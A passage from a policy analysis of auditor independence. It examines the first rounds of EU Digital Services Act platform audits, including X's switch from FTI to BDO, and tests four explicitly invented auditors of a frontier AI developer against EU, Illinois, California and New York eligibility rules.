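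The auditors were much more lenient on Articles 34 and 35, which require platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create for society. Only 9% of the 2025 conclusions on reducing risks were negative. According to Albert, X was the only service to receive a negative conclusion on these articles in the first round. Most auditors checked whether the platform had a documented process and whether its paperwork matched the law's headings.

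For example, a platform must assess the risks before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. The first audits of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search all recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this. An auditor could have picked a feature and judged whether the platform should have assessed it before launch, but that would have required deciding what "critical" means. These risk duties are the part of the Act most like an AI developer's safety framework, so the auditors' caution is a bad sign for audits in Illinois.

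Wikipedia's bad report in 2025 came from the same auditor it had used in 2024, which is a reason not to read too much into a platform keeping its auditor. Wikipedia had the highest share of negative conclusions in 2025, after being the only service with none in 2024. Part of the increase may be an artefact, because Holistic AI gave one opinion for each whole article and KPMG applied it to every obligation in that article.

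### X changes its auditor

The clearest dispute over an auditor concerns X. The Commission opened formal proceedings against the company in December 2023, and FTI audited it while they were under way. FTI was unusually blunt in its report, which X published as *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024). FTI found, for example, that X appeared to treat accounts with large followings or "verified" status differently from ordinary users when enforcing its rules.

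FTI also concluded that X had broken its duties to assess and reduce risks. As Albert recounts, X hadn't properly analysed how its recommender system, content moderation and advertising affected those risks. X told FTI that it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but didn't produce the assessment. Under X's "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, borderline posts stay online but fewer people see them. FTI objected that X had counted this policy only as a protection, although leaving such posts up can also cause harm.

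X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties. It argued that the law was still uncertain and that the Commission might reach a different view. For the next audit it hired BDO, another large accounting firm.

BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) gave no conclusion on ten provisions that the Commission was investigating, including the main risk duties. For another 14, it checked only the design of X's processes because the events those provisions cover hadn't occurred. Its conclusions on the remaining 51 were all positive or positive with comments. BDO's overall opinion was negative, but it said the opinion would have been "positive with comments" if not for the ten missing conclusions.

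| | FTI's audit of X, 2024 | BDO's audit of X, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties to assess and reduce risks | Negative on two main provisions | No conclusion on the main provisions |
| Other matters left open | Duties with too little evidence | Seven more provisions under investigation |
| Earlier work for X | The team had done none for at least 12 months | The firm had done no related non-audit work |
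| Fee that depends on the result | None | None |
| Professional standards | ISACA's, for IT auditors | International accountancy standards and ethics code |
| Proof of competence | Team profiles and certificates, but no supporting documents | Short statement citing professional standards |

Albert argues that X replaced a critical auditor, FTI, with one it could expect to withhold its opinion, BDO. Like EY, Deloitte and KPMG, BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, a coalition of accounting firms that advises its members not to give a conclusion in many cases where the Commission is already investigating. FTI didn't follow this advice.

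Whatever X's reason for changing auditors, in one year it went from being found in breach of its most important duties to having no negative finding on any duty. The timing is suspicious, but there is no evidence of why X made the change. Companies do replace auditors over price or service, and X may also have fixed some of the faults that FTI found, since most platforms' results improved that year. Article 37 allowed the change because it limits how long a platform can keep an auditor but not how quickly it can drop one.

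### What the declarations of interest disclosed

KPMG (2025) found that first-round reports generally included documents attesting that the auditor met the legal tests. These attestations are less reassuring than the rules themselves, because they are the auditor's own statements and, as the two audits of X show, can contain very little.

Article 37's 12-month ban on related services applies to the whole firm, but the declaration in X's published copy of the FTI report is mostly about the team. FTI declared that it had used only digital, privacy and security staff who hadn't worked on any X matter for at least 12 months. It also said it had made full checks for conflicts of interest, so it may well have met the firm-wide test. But the declaration leaves open whether colleagues elsewhere in the firm had been advising X.

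To show its competence, FTI described a team of ten, with names blacked out, that included former regulators and a machine learning specialist. It listed four professional certificates, two of them in project and programme management. It declined to attach documents proving its qualifications because anyone might then read them, but offered to share them confidentially on written request. FTI also wrote that it "routinely conducts audits" against the EU's digital services rules. This was the first round of audits under the Digital Services Act, so it presumably meant other kinds of work.

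In its shorter annex, BDO said that it had provided no related non-audit services, would receive no contingent fee, and followed the accountants' ethics code. The annex doesn't mention the 12-month periods before and after the audit. BDO's contract with X is also confidential in the published version, so readers can't check the payment terms or X's rights to end the contract.

Some of BDO's audit work looks thin as the report describes it. BDO gave a positive conclusion on X's compliance with a code of conduct on illegal hate speech that X had signed. Its procedure was to inspect the code and note that performance indicators and other information about moderating hate speech "were documented". Under the heading for results, BDO wrote "Not applicable". It also recorded no changes to X's systems in an audit period of more than ten months, which is surprising for a social network. Albert raised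 a broader doubt about BDO, writing that the UK's audit regulator had recently fined it £6.5 million over faked audit evidence in a case unrelated to X.

### When the Commission and the auditor disagreed

The Commission's own cases are the best available check on the auditors. The clearest conflict between the two concerns Stripchat, the only service with a wholly positive audit report in 2025. Bellissens (2026) reports in *European Commission finds that Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos are not complying* that on 26 March 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Stripchat had broken its duties to protect minors. It found that Stripchat and three similar sites hadn't assessed the risks to minors thoroughly enough.

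The Commission's findings against Stripchat are preliminary, and the company can contest them. Stripchat's auditor may also have had a looser benchmark, because the Commission published its guidelines on protecting minors only in July 2025. But a clean report followed within months by a preliminary finding of breach is also what outsiders would see if the audit had been lenient.

Pornhub is the opposite case. FTI, the auditor Pornhub paid, concluded in 2025 that the site wasn't protecting minors, and the Commission reached the same preliminary view in March 2026. Pornhub still refused to check the age of every visitor, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI rejected that argument and failed the site again in the third round.

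More often, the Commission has found a breach where the auditor gave no conclusion. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over its misleading blue checkmarks, its archive of advertisements and researchers' access to its data. BDO had left all three subjects out of its conclusions. In 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million for failing to assess and reduce the risk of illegal goods. KPMG had declined to judge those duties in the first round of audits.

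There is no clear example of the Commission clearing a platform that had failed its audit. By KPMG's count in January 2026, only three investigations had finished, two with binding commitments from the platform and one with a fine. In some cases, the Commission's findings can't be compared with an auditor's. Temu, for example, had not published an audit report by December 2025. The Commission fined it €200 million in May 2026 for failing to assess the risks of illegal products.

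### The researchers' criticisms and the firms' replies

Researchers have complained most about how little the reports reveal. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) found hundreds of pages of repetitive text. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, found significant problems in how the first 19 audits verified the data in platforms' transparency reports. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) looks at how auditors could use sampling and legal analysis of content to test what a platform does with posts as well as what its policies say. The audit firms partly agree with the criticism; KPMG, which audits TikTok, found that some reports didn't consistently say how the auditor had tested each obligation.

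The firms' main defence is that the law is vague. Platforms choose many of the benchmarks, as the rules intend, and BDO's report lists interpreting the requirements as X's responsibility. KPMG attributes the many qualified opinions on Articles 34 and 35 to the articles' broad and subjective wording and says more guidance is needed.

This is a good defence for the first round of audits, and there is some evidence that guidance helps. Scott and Jahangir found in the 2026 reports that most companies began to compare their child protection measures with the Commission's guidelines on minors after these were published. That gives auditors a standard that the platform didn't write. It doesn't guarantee that children are safer, and Scott and Jahangir also warn that these documents don't settle whether platforms keep users safe.

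The defence of withholding conclusions during an investigation is weaker. The accounting firms argue that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. BDO wrote that it had too little documentation of the reasons for the proceedings to design its tests. Albert suspects that the firms also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. Albert also notes that the researcher Daniel Holznagel doubts that withholding conclusions has a proper legal basis.

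An auditor never sees all the evidence that others hold, but it can say what it examined and what it concluded. FTI did this, and stated that its report didn't prejudge the Commission's decision. X had also received the Commission's preliminary findings on its checkmarks, advertisements and data access in July 2024, and could presumably have shown them to BDO. If auditors stay silent until every appeal is over, the platforms under the most suspicion will have the least complete audits, possibly for years. The Commission could settle this by saying whether it accepts these gaps, but it hadn't done so when Albert wrote in December 2025.

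The firms treat the gaps inconsistently. BDO called its opinion on X negative because of them, although the Commission's regulation reserves that label for reports with at least one negative conclusion. The auditor for Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion for the same reason. A reader comparing the overall results would think X had done worse.

### A short definition and a long one

The invented data suggest that New York's short definition needed a competence test. Under the EU's longer definition, no platform seems to have hired anyone as unqualified as an employer's own personnel department. That is a benefit, but the drawback is that few firms besides the large accounting firms have won the work, and most of those follow the same cautious advice from one industry group.

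FTI and BDO both declared that they met the longer definition, and both may have met it, but only one of them judged the platform's most important duties. An eligibility test can exclude auditors who have a stake in the result or don't understand the subject, but it can't make an eligible auditor willing to give an unwelcome answer, particularly when the client can switch to another auditor the following year.

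Neither regime has had much outside checking of its auditors. New York City rarely checked them, and in Europe the public sees a declaration with the useful parts removed. The Comptroller's staff needed to recheck only 32 short documents to show that the city's reviews were unreliable.

The Commission is better placed to do this than New York was. It receives the complete reports, including the evidence of competence that FTI kept out of the published version, and it has begun to reach its own findings on the same duties. It could compare the reports with its findings each year and publish the cases in which an auditor missed a breach or gave no conclusion without a good reason. It could also treat a clearly inadequate audit as a breach of Article 37 by the platform, which would give platforms a reason to avoid lenient auditors.

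## Four candidates tested against the definitions

The definitions come from laws about different audits, and no company needs an auditor who meets all of them. A firm that fails California's test may still be allowed to do the Illinois audit. AB 1405, as CalMatters reproduces it, exempts audits required by other statutes that took effect earlier, which on its face includes the Illinois audit. Testing the same candidates against every definition therefore compares the definitions, not anyone's legal duties. This section omits the vetoed SB 1047 because California never wrote the bill's rules on auditors.

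Suppose that a privately held frontier developer, worth $50 billion and large enough for the Illinois audit duty, wants an auditor to start work on 1 March 2029. For New York's rule, imagine that it sells its model as a hiring tool. For the Digital Services Act, imagine that it runs a very large platform built around the model. That isn't far-fetched, since the European Commission's delegated regulation already discusses how to audit platforms' chat functions that use large language models. (The auditor should examine the platform's own controls first, then choose tests according to how robust those controls are.)

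Four invented candidates apply. Each has registered in California and would charge an ordinary fee that doesn't depend on the result.

- **Candidate A** is a large accounting firm that audits the developer's accounts. Until five months ago it also had a consulting contract, under which it recommended a new process for approving model releases. The developer adopted the process almost unchanged. A has hired outside safety researchers for other jobs but has never tested a frontier model.
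- **Candidate B** is a non-profit evaluator. Four months ago, at the developer's request, it tested the same model before release and took no fee. The developer fixed one weakness that B found and relied on the results when it approved the release. It also gives B free access for B's other research, which would otherwise cost $300,000 a year, or 3% of B's budget.
- **Candidate C** is a start-up with revenue of $5 million, of which $2 million (40%) came from auditing this developer last year. A venture fund owns 20% of C and has a seat on its board. The same fund owns 8% of the developer.
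- **Candidate D** is a university research group with a secure laboratory and several widely used model evaluations. One member left the developer's safety team eight months ago, after helping to write the tests that the developer runs before each release, and has since sold their shares. The university's $2 billion endowment has money in another venture fund, and its share of that fund's stake in the developer is worth about $100,000.

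Neither B nor D has ever audited a company's compliance with a law.

| Definition | A: accounting firm | B: non-profit | C: start-up | D: university group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 rule | Pass | Unclear | Unclear | Fail |
| Digital Services Act | Fail | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Illinois SB 315 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| California AB 1405 | Unclear | Fail | Fail | Fail |
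| California SB 813, minimum criteria | Unclear | Pass | Unclear | Unclear |
| EU Code | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |

"Fail" means that, on the most natural reading of the text, the candidate would be ineligible if it started on 1 March. "Unclear" means a competent lawyer could argue either side. Illinois is the only place where this developer would certainly need an auditor, and its definition does not clearly qualify or disqualify any of the four candidates.

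### The accounting firm

A's main problem is the consulting contract, which makes it ineligible under the Digital Services Act because the contract ended less than 12 months before the audit. Auditing the developer's accounts doesn't count against A under the Act, and it helps A in Illinois, since accountants' ethics rules already bar the firm from owning shares in a company whose accounts it audits. But it is unclear whether an "independent" auditor in Illinois may review an approval process that it recommended.

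California lets licensed accountants follow their own profession's code, so A's position under AB 1405 depends on whether the developer's managers made the decisions themselves. They adopted A's proposal almost unchanged, which counts against A, but minutes showing that they considered alternatives would help. A's status under SB 813 will stay unclear until the state agency decides whether a firm can manage this kind of conflict, for instance by using different staff.

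A fails the EU Code because it has no experience evaluating models. It passes New York's test because it advised on how to approve releases but didn't work on the tool.

Real accounting firms have ties at least as close as A's. EY, for instance, audits both the finances and the platforms of Meta and of Google's parent, Alphabet. Accounting firms also do business with AI developers. In May 2024 PwC announced it would become OpenAI's first reseller and largest business customer, and in October 2025 Deloitte announced it would make Anthropic's Claude available to more than 470,000 staff.

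A customer has a fairly mild conflict, because it mostly wants the product to work and may even benefit from a strict audit. Reselling is a more serious conflict, since a reseller earns less if a critical report puts buyers off. If A resold the developer's hiring tool, it would fail New York's test for distributing it. In Illinois, a reseller's commission might not count as a financial interest in the developer, because it is a share of sales and not a stake in the company. AB 1405 leaves accountants to their own professional codes, but those codes restrict close business relationships with audit clients, so a large resale agreement would probably still be a problem.

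Smaller accounting firms also want this work. Grant Thornton's *Digital Services Act (DSA) Article 37 Independent Audit* offers platforms "DSA assurance that makes each audit cycle easier". Although this may only mean better-organised paperwork, a platform should ask any firm that advertises this way whether it also sells readiness assessments, which would disqualify it.

### The non-profit

Article 37, in the European Union's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, restricts "non-audit services" and doesn't mention payment. B fails because it tested the model at the developer's request four months ago, even though it took no money. It could argue that unpaid testing is research and not a service, and the argument would be stronger if B had chosen the tests for its own purposes and published everything it found.

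AB 1405 excludes B because the audit would cover a release decision that relied on B's own test. New York's rule might exclude B too, because the developer changed the model after B found a weakness.

In Illinois, it isn't clear whether the free access B gets for its other research counts as a financial interest. B also has no compliance audits to demonstrate its competence. The lack of audits is probably the bigger problem, since B could start paying for the access.

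B passes the EU Code and SB 813's minimum criteria because it could easily do without 3% of its budget, and so doesn't depend on the developer. The Code obliges signatories to give their evaluators adequate access and computing budgets, so free access for the evaluation itself can't be disqualifying. Testing on the developer's own computers could let the developer read the test questions, but under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, signatories commit not to undermine an outside evaluation by storing or analysing what evaluators type, or what the model replies, without the evaluators' express permission.

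The closest real organisation to B is METR. METR says it is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models, for its evaluations, research and engineering. It promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose any that remain in its reports on companies, which is close to what Illinois requires for audit staff.

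METR also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or at their direction. It seems to have tightened its policy. In an undated post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder was open to such donations if they made up less than half of METR's funding and didn't come from senior decision-makers. The post also listed free model access among METR's conflicting incentives, and noted that several developers kept providing it when METR wasn't running an evaluation for them. Given this disclosure, a buyer can ask what the access would cost and what METR would do without it.

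METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments. If a law like Article 37 applied to frontier developers, an evaluator with recent contracts like these would be ineligible to audit four of the six companies in the White House accord. AB 1405's rule would be less restrictive because it depends on what the audit covers. For example, METR reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing its gpt-oss models in 2025 and published its recommendations with an account of OpenAI's follow-up. An evaluator in that position could argue that OpenAI designed the tests and that the evaluator only gave advice.

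B's pass under the Code also depends on its security. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed", which cover METR's model access and relationships with developers as well as technical secrets. Such limits reduce the harm one careless or dishonest employee can do, but they don't show how well an evaluator's computers would resist an outside attack, so a signatory should ask for security test results as well as the policy.

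### The start-up

C's investor is a bigger problem than its fees. The fund has a seat on C's board and owns 8% of the developer, a stake worth $4 billion. If C is worth $20 million, the fund's 20% of C is worth $4 million. A critical audit that reduced the developer's value by 1% would cost the fund $40 million, ten times the value of its stake in C.

This disqualifies C under the Digital Services Act, which bars any conflict of interest, and under AB 1405, because a reasonable outsider would expect the relationship to affect C's judgment. The EU Code excludes C because C gets 40% of its revenue from the developer, although a signatory might argue that this is not financial dependence.

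The other three cells are unclear. New York's list of forbidden ties covers the auditor's own interests in the vendor, not those of the auditor's investor, so only the general requirement of impartial judgment could exclude C. Under SB 813, the state agency could accept safeguards such as keeping the fund's director out of all discussion of the audit. In Illinois, the ban on financial interests doesn't seem to cover a shared investor, and C has done the job before. On the wording alone, C probably has the best case of the four there, although outsiders would have the most reason to distrust it.

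Some evaluators have adopted stricter limits than any of the laws. FAR.AI's policy, in *We are committed to transparency*, caps its combined revenue from for-profit AI developers and charities acting on their behalf at 10% of its total revenue. C would need total revenue of $20 million to fit its $2 million contract under that cap, and it could then have no other AI developer as a client.

The cap works for an organisation that gets at least nine-tenths of its income from outside the AI industry. A firm that specialises in auditing AI developers couldn't adopt it, because nearly all its income would come from them. A limit on income from each client makes more sense for such a firm than a limit on income from the whole industry, because the danger is that one developer can punish it for a bad report.

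Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes an approach to money that differs from METR's. Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay fair market value. It refuses payment that depends on the outcome, as well as other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation.

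An evaluator that takes no fee has no fee to lose, but it needs donors to subsidise work for some of the richest companies in the world, and it may still want free access from them. Charging the market rate lets an evaluator hire more staff and do more audits, but makes it depend on keeping its clients. For compulsory annual audits, charging is probably better, provided that no single client supplies too much of the income. FAR.AI also prefers to charge developers market rates where practical, to avoid subsidising private companies.

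Apollo's rules would stop a developer from buying a stake in its evaluator, but the points it has published don't mention an investor that owns parts of both companies, as C's investor does. This omission matters more now that Apollo has changed its legal form. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, the organisation that had housed it, to become a public benefit corporation, which has a stated public purpose but can take outside investors. It also announced new governance rules to protect its mission.

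The same announcement included a separate product team, which will first build tools to monitor AI agents. Suppose a developer bought one of these tools and the tool's maker later audited the developer's monitoring. Using a different team for the audit would help, but the company would still be assessing a product it sells. AB 1405 would probably exclude the company from that part of the audit, but the Illinois rule on financial interests wouldn't.

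### The university group

D's former employee left eight months ago, which is too recent for AB 1405's 12-month rule. New York's rule is stricter in this case. It defines an auditor as a "person or group", so one member's past work on the tool would seem to disqualify the whole group for as long as that member belongs to it.

The Digital Services Act has no fixed rule for individuals, so D's eligibility would depend on what the former employee did in the audit. Reviewing the developer's pre-release tests would be a clear conflict, but checking its advertising archive might not be. D's eligibility is also uncertain under SB 813, and harder to settle, because the state agency will designate organisations in general, perhaps years before a particular audit. The agency will therefore have to judge whether D has a good procedure for handling conflicts rather than whether this conflict is acceptable.

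In Illinois, D could deal with the former employee by disclosing the old job in the report. The endowment is harder to deal with. A research group usually isn't a legal person, so the developer would sign its contract with the university, and the ban on financial interests would apply to the university. A stake of $100,000 is 0.005% of the endowment, and possibly nobody in the research group knows about it, but the Illinois ban has no exception for small or indirect holdings. D's lack of audit experience adds to the doubt about whether D qualifies.

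A buyer considering a university as an auditor should therefore check the whole university's ties to the developer, not only the research team's. The developer may have paid for a professorship in another department, licensed one of the university's patents, or given every student free use of its chatbot. Most of these ties would be harmless, but a general ban on conflicts could cover some of them, and the researchers are unlikely to have a list of them.

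D easily qualifies under the EU Code, because D has the expertise and a secure laboratory, and a former employee who has sold their shares no longer depends on the developer.

### What each candidate could do about it

| Step | Problems it would solve | Problems it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a person from the team | D's former employee, under every definition | Conflicts that belong to the whole organisation, as with A, B and C |
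| Wait | D's former employee under AB 1405, after four months; A's and B's earlier services under the Digital Services Act | A's approval process, while the developer still uses it; C's investor |
| Form a consortium | A's lack of experience with models; B's and D's lack of audit experience | Any member's conflict of interest |
| Disclose | D's former employee in Illinois | Bans on financial interests, related services or reviewing one's own work |
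| Divide the audit | B's earlier test under AB 1405 | A's approval process, which affects too much of the audit |

D's problem is the easiest to fix. Taking the former employee off the team would satisfy AB 1405 at once and should satisfy New York's rule, provided that they have no undisclosed role in the audit. But if that person was the group's only expert on biological risk, D would lack the skills for that part of the audit. Waiting until 1 July would also satisfy AB 1405, but D should still keep the former employee away from tests that they wrote.

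Waiting would be a much greater burden for B, and not worthwhile for one audit. Its pre-release test ended on 1 November 2028, so under the European rule it could start an audit on 1 November 2029. If the audit took three months, B would also have to promise not to provide related services for another year, until February 2031. It would go 27 months without testing the developer's models, and a developer that released a major model every four months would launch at least six in that time without B's help.

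B would do better to leave the audit to others and keep testing. If it wanted the audit, it could ask the developer to appoint a second auditor for the release decision that relied on B's test. That might satisfy AB 1405, but not the Digital Services Act, under which B could not audit any part of the subject it had tested until the 12 months had passed.

A could start a European audit on 1 October 2029 if it sold the developer no more related advice before then and their relationship created no other conflict. In California and Illinois, waiting would help only if someone else redesigned the approval process. Moving A's consultants off the audit wouldn't be enough, because the advice came from the firm.

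C can't remove its conflict of interest without its investor's help. The fund could sell its shares in C, which are worth only a thousandth of its stake in the developer. Giving up the board seat would help less, because C would still know what its owner wanted. C would also need to rely less on the developer's fees, which make up 40% of its income. Disclosing a share that large would alert readers to be careful, but it wouldn't make C eligible under the Code. In the meantime, C could audit developers in which the fund has no stake.

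A consortium solves only a shortage of skills. The Commission's regulation lets an auditor obtain missing expertise from outside, but the platform should verify that the auditor can do so in time for the audit. The regulation also recommends putting the eligibility conditions into the contract, so that a member who develops a conflict of interest during the audit is in breach. A and B together would have excellent skills but would not qualify under the Digital Services Act, because each has provided related services too recently.

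The best team available to this developer would pair D, without the former employee, with a different accounting firm that has sold the developer no consulting. The accounting firm would lead the audit, examine the records and sign the report, while D would assess the quality of the model tests as a subcontractor. In Illinois, the ban on financial interests probably wouldn't apply to the endowment's small holding, because the developer would retain the accounting firm and the holding would belong to a subcontractor. The report should still disclose the holding.

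This team should satisfy New York's rule, the Digital Services Act and AB 1405, as long as the university has no larger tie to the developer. It would have a good case in Illinois and under SB 813's minimum criteria. Under the EU Code, the developer could use D alone, or B.

B and the former employee could still provide evidence. The auditors could read B's test results and ask how it obtained them, and they could interview the former employee about how the developer wrote its tests. Neither would help decide the conclusions. The developer would still need to ask the new accounting firm whether it resells the developer's models.
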